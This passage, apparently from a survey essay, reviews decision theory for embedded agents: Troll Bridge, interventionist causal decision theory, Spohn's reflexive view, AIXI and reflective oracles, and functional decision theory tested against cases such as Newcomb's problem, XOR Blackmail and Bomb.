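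That isn't enough to make its expectations sensible. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a professor who considers slashing the tyres of his own car. He knows that he is a competent decision maker, so he infers that if he slashed them, he would have an excellent reason, such as needing an excuse to miss something he dreads. This inference may be fair about a case in which he does slash them, but it gives him no reason to slash them now.

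Logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method of treating probabilities as market prices, has a similar weakness. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The resulting prices make the $10 look worse than the $5, so the agent takes the $5. That voids the bets, so the trader loses nothing and can make them again next time. A comment on the essay points out that the correct payoffs are provable, so the market would get this case right if it obeyed the basic rules of logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The weakness matters more when the agent has to learn payoffs from experience.

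One remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally picks an option at random. Bets about the $10 then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take it almost every time. But a random choice can be disastrous, and it can have different effects from a deliberate one. Suppose the agent gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does, it can't tell when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent tries. The agent therefore learns that the $10 pays more, nearly always takes it, and misses the larger reward.

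### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a harder test for these agents, using results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Taking the bridge is worth 10 if the bridge holds, and wading across is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason".

The agent is certain of everything it can prove. It takes the option with the higher expected utility and wades if there is a tie. It also follows a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes it take any option to which it gives probability 0. The troll counts this rule as a dumb reason to cross. If the agent's theory is consistent, it will never cross for this reason, so the bridge seems safe. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

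1. Suppose B is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if B is provable, B is true. The theory can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

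The agent is now certain that the bridge would blow up, so it wades. It would do the same if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and it were almost sure that its theory was consistent. In Demski's version for agents that act only on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's theory is inconsistent, and the agent also refuses to cross. That refusal is easier to defend, since the agent can't prove that its theory is consistent. But this agent is also certain of an explosion, when it should arguably be unsure.

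Exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count it as another dumb reason to cross. An agent that uses logical induction and explores may cross successfully for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then stop when it discovers the proof of B. An agent that learns by trial and error without logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

Demski compares the problem to the medical cases that causal decision theorists use against EDT, in which someone gives up a harmless pleasure because it is a sign of illness. Here the agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign that its theory is inconsistent.

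A commenter replies that the agent's reasoning seems sane. If the agent would cross only after proving that crossing was safe, then if it crossed, it would have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the agent should expect an explosion. Demski answers that a chess player considering a move has to work out its consequences without assuming that she would be insane to make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it. He also objects that the agent reasons as if its choice about crossing could control whether arithmetic is consistent. Both objections seem right, but neither gives the agent another way to reason.

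Demski doesn't expect such cases to be common, and he allows that Troll Bridge may simply be too hard. But the problem makes the chicken rule difficult to rely on. Agents without the rule are open to spurious proofs, which he thinks are much more common, but agents that follow it can fail at the bridge. Eisenstat's original example also defeats the proposals it was aimed at, which rank alternatives by the length of proofs. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski still describes the problem as "real and concerning", although he sees possible solutions. One possibility he raises in *Troll Bridge* is a full account of logical counterfactuals, from which an agent could work out what would be true if its program returned an option that it doesn't return.

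## Can an agent's model of the world include the agent?

The agents that go wrong because of Löb's theorem have the source code of their whole world, including their own source code. Most agents have a much rougher model of the world and must decide how much of themselves to include in it.

The question already arises for causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the others it directly influences. In one graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to her choice and to the prediction, and from the choice and the prediction to the money she gets. Her choice has a cause, like any other event. In another kind of graph, something outside the system sets the choice, so no arrow leads into it.

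Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates the difference with a substance whose users rarely get a certain disease. Perhaps the substance does nothing, and the people who take it care more about their health and exercise more. In that case, learning that a man takes it gives us reason to expect him to stay well. But if researchers pay him to take it as part of an experiment, his taking it no longer suggests that he exercises. The payment is an intervention, meaning a cause that sets a variable independently of its usual causes. To calculate what follows from an intervention, we delete the arrows that lead into the variable and leave the rest of the graph unchanged.

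### Is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the debate between CDT and EDT comes down to this distinction. They held that both sides can use EDT's formula. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that the closed box is full. If she treats one-boxing as an event with ordinary causes, it is a sign of the disposition that the predictor detected, so her confidence that the box is full, given that she one-boxes, is 99%. If she treats it as an intervention, her confidence stays at 50% whichever act she supposes, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Meek and Glymour describe the dispute as "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" rather than a difference in norms (quoted in Stern, *Decision and Intervention*).

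But an agent in Newcomb's problem has good evidence that she isn't intervening, because the predictor is right 99% of the time and could not have foreseen her choice if she were. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a two-boxer could reply that only causally autonomous choices are genuine, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if she were intervening, even if she is confident that she isn't. One-boxers can fairly ask why she should ignore the case she thinks much more likely, and the dispute is then about norms again.

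Schwarz objects that there may be no intervention for the agent to make. Suppose her disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because his evidence about her disposition is imperfect. Nothing else could have set the choice, but she still has to choose. A robot running a deterministic program is in the same position. Some interventions are also not choices. Random electrical disturbances in her muscles that occasionally move her hand count as interventions in the technical sense, but she would be mistaken to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that a muscle twitch produced it.

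A further problem, which Schwarz credits to Stern, arises when the agent is unsure of the chances. Suppose she knows that smoking is harmless and is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.9, and so is her chance of getting cancer. On the second, both chances are 0.1. Each hypothesis treats the two events as independent. But if she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, she becomes 90% confident in the first hypothesis, so her probability of cancer is

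0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she supposes that she doesn't, it is 0.18. She would therefore avoid smoking because of a correlation that she knows to be spurious.

Schwarz's remedy is to evaluate each act separately under each causal hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by her present confidence in each hypothesis. Her probability of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not she smokes. This is essentially the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the method recommends two-boxing without using the concept of an intervention.

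Stern tries to save Meek and Glymour's idea by requiring that, for a choice to be genuine, all the agent's options must have equal chances just before she chooses. Smoking would then have a chance of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so it would not be evidence for either. He argues that constraints of this kind also help with evidence about the effects of a choice. In his example, a pregnant woman learns for certain that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birthweight, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition. Her smoking would help explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely, even though smoking does nothing to prevent it. EDT could therefore recommend that she take up smoking, even if her choice is an intervention.

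Stern claims that the condition would solve these problems together, but doesn't insist that it is true. The condition is hard to accept for anyone who regards choices as the outputs of algorithms, because it implies that the car at the river never makes a genuine choice. Before the car starts its deterministic program, the chance that it will return "bridge" is already 1.

### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

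Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's credences about her own acts are useless in deliberation. He also concluded that her acts have no causes in her own model, because she would need probabilities for an act to represent how it depends on its causes. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn uses this conclusion to defend a form of compatibilism. An observer's graph includes the causes of the agent's act, and deleting the arrows that lead into the act produces the graph she uses to deliberate. Spohn regards neither perspective as more basic.

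Spohn defended two-boxing for decades, then changed his mind without giving up CDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) develops his new view with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he has formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks his intention, and if he passes, he gets the money whether or not he drinks. He can see in advance that by noon he will have no reason to drink, so it seems that he can't form the intention.

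A graph with nodes only for drinking, the illness, the scan and the reward supports this pessimism, because drinking at noon has no effect on the scan. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the whole state of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If the man makes up his mind before midnight, his decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. The reward is worth more to him than avoiding the illness, so he should decide to drink. Being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so he drinks at noon.

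Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and her act, she should decide to one-box. All the arrows are ordinary causal ones, so he claims this is still CDT. He would not advise giving up smoking if a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

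An agent can also leave her decision out of the graph, but then the graph needs an arrow from her act to the earlier prediction. This arrow looks like backwards causation, but it only shows that the act and the prediction have a common cause missing from the graph. The arrow can't point the other way, because the agent's graph has no arrows into her acts, and deleting the arrow would lose the information about the common cause.

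Ellery Eells drew a different graph in 1982, in which an unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. Since the agent knows her own state of mind, she learns nothing more about the earlier factor or the prediction from her act, and she should two-box. The case for one-boxing therefore depends on whether the predictor responded to the decision itself or to something earlier.

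In the usual story, the agent learns about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to her. Similarly, people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He admits this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. It does seem weak, because an agent who only discovers a commitment has nothing left to decide when she reaches the boxes.

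Spohn's graph also can't include everything about the agent. The decision node represents her present state of mind, but if that state contained the whole graph, the graph would have to contain itself. Spohn therefore takes the state at the node to be the simpler model, which has no decision node. He thinks any model of a mind reflecting on itself has to leave something out in this way.

### Making the decision rule a node

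*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the agent by two nodes, one for her choice and one for her decision rule, which gives a choice for everything she might observe. Other variables also have nodes for the mechanisms that govern them. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the choice and the mechanism that produces the prediction, so the graph doesn't need a node for a vague "disposition".

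Three theories can then use nearly the same graph but do different things to it. The table covers the usual Newcomb's problem and a version in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if he predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose she sees it full.

| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent |
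|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Suppose she learns that she makes this choice, given what she sees | One box | Two boxes |
| CDT | Set the choice from outside, given what she sees | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| FDT | Set the decision rule, ignoring what she sees | One box | One box |

In the transparent version, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of the box, because she can see them. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. FDT still evaluates the rule from her position before she looked, when the rule influenced the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal theorist would also one-box if she set the rule and ignored what she sees.

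CDT and EDT require different evidence for estimating the value of an option. An evidential theorist could watch similar agents who face the same problem. A causal theorist would need an experiment in which someone assigns choices at random and the predictor can't foresee the assignments.

In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, both agents' rules come from the same source code. In functional decision theory (FDT), setting the agent's rule has to mean changing what that code produces everywhere, so her copy's rule changes too. If it meant changing only her own physical program, her copy's rule would stay the same.

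The person who draws these graphs already knows what influences what, and represents all of the agent's reasoning with one or two nodes. But an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs hypotheses detailed enough to generate its observations. If the agent is part of that world, a complete hypothesis also has to reproduce the agent.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. In outline, it chooses as follows.

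1. It considers every program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment.
2. It gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra binary digit. A program of 10 digits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with 20.
3. It discards every program whose output doesn't match the percepts so far.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs, on the assumption that it will keep choosing in this way.

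No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because doing so would require solving the halting problem. If a candidate program has run for a long time without returning the next percept, AIXI has to determine whether it ever will.

Some problems that no program can solve are still limit-computable: a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when it has. For the halting problem, the program answers "runs for ever" and changes its answer if the program it is simulating stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI isn't even limit-computable, although there is a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within a chosen small margin of the best possible.

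AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program does what AIXI does, so none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world that contains AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that AIXI also can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. Some of its hypotheses may match the opponent's moves for a while, but none reproduces how the opponent would move in every situation.

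Giving the agent and its hypotheses the same time limit wouldn't remove the mismatch. Lloyd's second result implies that an agent that could predict every program that meets a deadline would sometimes miss that deadline itself.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. An embedded agent, which is part of the world it models, can't safely assume this.

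The most direct fix is for the agent to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter examined that assumption. In their version, Joint AIXI, each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, which changes what the agent expects from the world. They describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

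In one very simple environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, Joint AIXI provably never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its action. No such sequence is computable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence by its own choices.

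The failure also depends on the fact that Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another digit. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem, so the result only partly supports the assumption that Joint AIXI fails.

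### Reflective oracles

AIXI is outside its own set of hypotheses because it is more powerful than the programs in the set. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced a device that can remove this difference. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. The programs can also toss coins. Each question names a program, an input, a possible output and a number p, and asks whether the program returns that output with probability greater than p. For programs that always stop, the rules are:

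- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a contrary car asks the oracle whether the car will take the bridge with probability greater than 1/2. The car takes the tunnel if the answer is yes and the bridge if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the car takes the bridge with probability 1 − q.

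1. If q is greater than 1/2, the car takes the bridge with probability less than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
2. If q is less than 1/2, the car takes the bridge with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
3. If q is exactly 1/2, the car takes the bridge with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, so a q of 1/2 is allowed.

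Answering yes half the time is therefore the only consistent behaviour. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a more abstract version of this example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. No forecast shown to Bob could be accurate, because he saw an exact number and defied it. The car can't do this, because asking about different values of p lets it estimate its probability of taking the bridge as closely as it likes, but never exactly.

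An obedient car, which takes the bridge if the oracle answers yes and the tunnel if it answers no, has the opposite problem of too many consistent answers. The oracle can answer always yes, always no, or yes half the time, so the car's route can depend on which reflective oracle it uses. In fixed-point decision theory, the car instead picks the prediction that leads to the shortest journey.

The oracle counts any probability that a program never stops as probability that it returns some output. It therefore doesn't solve the halting problem, but no program could replace it, because the replacement would have to tell programs that return "bridge" from programs that return "tunnel", which no program can do in every case.

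The original proof that reflective oracles exist uses a fixed-point argument that doesn't show how to construct one. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one is limit-computable. A program can therefore keep improving its approximation to that oracle's behaviour, but its current answers don't show how close the approximation is.

Reflective oracles let agents model one another without endless simulation. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) explains that agents that follow CDT and use the same reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI.) In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. The only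 equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

The reflective version of AIXI considers programs that can consult the oracle and is itself such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like it. In game theory, an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if, roughly, they don't rule out what the other players actually do. This is hard to arrange when every player also chooses the best response to her beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about strategies in the set. They prove that some limit-computable agents come close to a Nash equilibrium with probability approaching 1, even in a computable game whose rules the agents don't know at the start. These agents repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according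 to its current probability and act on it for a while.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. It is easier to approximate than AIXI, because a program can approach its behaviour by approximating the oracle. They regard its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, since it is unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself. The construction also matches the agent's computing power to its world's partly by giving the world more, since programs in that world can use the oracle too.

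### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles to describe an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. Like AIXI, the agent has unlimited computing power, but each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent chooses, its surroundings and any other agents. As it learns, it becomes less uncertain about both itself and the world.

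Such an agent's actions can be evidence about what others will do. Two agents may be alike because they have a common origin, as organisms with the same genes or copies of one AI model do, or because they separately found the same solution to a problem. The agent doesn't need to read anyone's source code to use this evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it cooperates, as EDT advises.

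The agent expects similarity because it gives more weight to short programs. Suppose describing an agent takes 1,000 binary digits. A universe with two unrelated agents of this length needs about 2,000 digits for them, but one with two copies needs only about 1,000, plus a short instruction to run the program twice. The second universe therefore starts with far more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with this kind of preference, the agent's beliefs always connect its way of choosing with its environment to some degree.

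They also define new kinds of equilibrium, inspired by Spohn's earlier work on games. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its acts relate to other agents' acts. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and that agents using reflective oracles can meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

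Meulemans and colleagues think their results support the view that it is rational for embedded agents to reason much as EDT advises. The results show that an agent can have consistent beliefs in which its own acts are evidence about others. But a causal theorist can accept those beliefs and deny that the evidence is a reason to cooperate. The causal agents that MIRI describes use the same kind of oracle and would defect against a copy, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Including the agent in its own model therefore doesn't settle whether it should cooperate, and the difference in behavior comes from the decision rule that the designer builds in.

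## What should an agent do if it is choosing its algorithm's output?

An agent who expects her copy to act as she does still needs a rule for choosing. The rule in functional decision theory (FDT) is like CDT's, except that the agent sets the output of her decision function instead of her physical act.

FDT has two immediate predecessors. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the blog Less Wrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010. Under both theories, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the result of its own computation. Under Dai's theory, the agent should also judge its choices by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

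### The rule

In simplified notation, FDT's rule is

FDT(x) = argmax E(V | do(F(x) = a)), over the available actions a

Here x is what the agent observes, F(x) is the output of her decision function for that observation, and V is the utility she gets. The "do" marks an intervention that sets F(x) to a and updates everything that depends on it. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

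The graph needs arrows from F(x) to everything that subjunctively depends on it, including her own act, the acts of copies and accurate predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing these arrows. They also admit that all but one of the outputs she considers are mathematically impossible, since a function has only one output for each input. The rule refers to itself, because the graph has a node for the result of running the rule on that same graph. They regard this as harmless because the agent needs a name for the result, not its value, and because a 1938 theorem of Kleene's shows how a program can contain a description of itself.

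In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the agent's act and the prediction, so the values are the same as EDT's: $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. An agent who follows this reasoning will soon be almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore that the closed box is full. Taking the extra $1,000 as well still has the lower value, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that F returns "two-box", and in that case the predictor would probably have left the closed box empty.

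In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that most predictors wouldn't work like this. One might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. F then has no influence on the prediction, so FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks FDT therefore loses much of its appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method. Several defenders of FDT accept the recommendation to two-box here. An Englishwoman who takes one box will find it empty, so she seems to gain nothing by leaving the $1,000.

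In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, F determines both acts, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. But *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that setting the output of one's own algorithm doesn't ensure cooperation with a twin whose algorithm is slightly different. It favours a version of FDT that uses conditional probabilities instead, and so is closer to EDT.

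### How FDT differs from EDT

The smoking lesion is the best-known medical case that causal theorists use against EDT. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

If all smokers have the lesion and nobody else does, EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Abstaining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so EDT recommends abstaining. In FDT's graph, no arrow runs from F to the lesion, because whether the agent has the lesion doesn't depend on any calculation of what she will do. If she gives herself a 30% chance of having it, her chance of escaping the cancer is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.696 whatever F returns. Abstaining is worth $696,000 and smoking $697,000, so FDT recommends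 smoking.

This is the usual example, but Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused". The lesion leads people to smoke by changing what they want, so an agent who doesn't know whether she has it can't know her own desires. If she feels the craving, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. And in a population that followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

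Soares and Levinstein therefore use a case called XOR Blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He writes to ask for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. His letter explains all this. Once she has the letter, paying means she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. An agent who follows EDT would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

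FDT recommends refusing, because F's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. Suppose the prior chance of termites is 1%. If F's output on receiving the letter is "pay", she loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases and $1,000 in the other 99%, an average loss of $10,990. If the output is "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 in 1% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average loss of $10,000. CDT also recommends refusing.

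### Why seeing the money makes no difference

FDT gives a different answer from both older theories when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. In that version, the predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw that the second box was full.

An agent who follows CDT or EDT raises her probability that the box is full to 1 before comparing the options. An agent who follows FDT uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing. If she sees a full box, she is choosing F(full), and if she sees an empty one, she is choosing F(empty). Assuming that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the values of the two settings of F(full) are:

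- One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. Although the box in front of her is full, she imagines that if she took both, she would probably be looking at an empty one.

MacAskill worries that such an agent can't learn. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier probabilities, it seems she should order avocado. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theory in the discussion of MacAskill's note, replies that the earlier probabilities apply to policies. The policy "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always order avocado" even by her old beliefs, so she orders hummus. Judging a policy in advance usually leads to the same choice as updating on the evidence. The two differ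 when something in the world depends on what the agent would do after seeing evidence that she may never see.

### The case for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes to a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in town, paying gains her nothing, so an agent who follows CDT or EDT wouldn't pay. She knows this, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and she dies. An agent who follows FDT would pay, so she can make the promise honestly and survives.

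The two problems have the same structure, with the rescue in place of the full box. Yet many people think it rational both to pay the driver and to take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about these cases are unreliable. They acknowledge that the desert story has moral overtones, since the agent would be cheating the driver who saved her life. This weakens the story as evidence for FDT, because people may favour paying out of gratitude.

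A causal theorist who hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes his forecast would bind herself to one-box, because doing so would cause him to fill the box. In the smoking lesion problem, she wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't affect whether she has the lesion. This is good evidence that the two problems differ, although causal theorists often treat them alike. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act as though one had. Causal theorists can reject that step, because only the early commitment affects what is in the box.

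Soares and Levinstein look for cases with less disputed answers. One is Arif Ahmed's variant of the case in which a man must avoid Death by going to Damascus or Aleppo. In this variant, Death predicts the man's own choice perfectly, and survival is worth $1,000. For $1 the man can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, and use it to pick the city. Under FDT, choosing either city himself is worth nothing, because Death will be there, and buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A causal theorist calculates as if Death's location were independent of his choice. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, going to either seems to be worth $500, so he chooses a city without buying the coin and dies there.

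Soares and Levinstein concede that some version of CDT might recommend the coin. They designed Death on Olympus as a counterexample to every standard version. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death meets him there and −$1 if not. Going to either city is worth $1,000 if Death is elsewhere and $0 if Death is there. Wherever Death is, both cities pay more than Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he would get $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city.

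EDT also recommends the coin and the climb, so these cases count only against CDT, and XOR Blackmail counts only against EDT. FDT gives the answers Soares and Levinstein want in all three cases. A committed causal theorist may see Olympus as another Newcomb's problem, but passing up a 50% chance of survival to save $1 is hard to defend.

### Bomb

Cases can also count against FDT. MacAskill's example is Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent learns from a note that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

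FDT recommends Left. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 million. If her function returns "Left" on seeing the bomb, there will almost certainly be no bomb, and her expected loss is $10,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴, a tiny fraction of a cent. If it returns "Right", she almost certainly loses $100. FDT would recommend Right only if burning to death were worse for her than losing $10²⁶.

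This conflicts with what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. The agent in Bomb knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100.

Demski replies that the agent in Bomb is like a gambler who takes a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds, loses, and complains that the bet was bad. Another commenter compares MacAskill to someone who calls plane crash victims stupid for boarding. But the agent can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back and a passenger in a falling plane can't get off.

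A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a closer comparison in the same discussion. A predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. The predictor will pay her winnings only if he predicts that she would pay when she loses. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average, and one who wouldn't gains nothing. Once she has lost, however, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar. An agent known to obey the principle therefore can't profit from the bet, just as she can't get a lift out of the desert.

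These examples show that obeying the principle can leave an agent worse off. MacAskill can accept this and say that it is good to be a person who pays, but that paying is still the wrong act.

Some defenders answer that the agent may be the simulation. If the simulation also sees a bomb in Left, she can't tell whether she is real, and taking Left inside the simulation keeps the bomb out of the real box. A commenter sympathetic to updateless theory objects that if she cares only about herself, her choice matters to her only if she is real, and then Left kills her. The commenter concludes that updateless theory doesn't fit people with such selfish values, though it may suit an AI built without them. If the simulation instead sees an empty Left box, the bomb means that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, so even updateless theory recommends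 Right.

### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives two further cases. In Blackmail, somebody threatens to reveal a ruinous secret about the agent unless she pays $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not perfectly, and the agent is sure she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed.

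FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer predicts the agent accurately enough, and how accurate that is depends on the stakes. Yudkowsky and Soares work out a similar case in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. An agent who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse suffers the damage only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. If that happens 0.09% of the time, she loses $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If it happens 0.11% of the time, she loses $1,100 on average, so FDT recommends paying. If the damage is the same but the demand is $1, as in Schwarz's case, FDT recommends refusing only if the error rate is below one in a million.

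Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also proposes giving agents different values as another way to make them resist blackmail. A proud agent who would rather be ruined than give in will refuse under CDT. Likewise, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own never does worse by staying silent. This may well explain why people evolved pride and concern for others, but it doesn't settle what an agent who lacks those feelings should do.

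In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man might never have been born. So FDT recommends having children, and he is miserable if he follows it, while an agent who follows CDT stays childless and happy.

Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replies that Procreation is unfair to FDT, since the man was choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow. The comparison also gives the two agents different problems, because only the FDT agent's father used the same theory as his son. If both fathers had, the CDT agent would probably not have been born. That is a fair answer to the claim that CDT agents do better here, but it gives the man no reason to have children, since he already exists.

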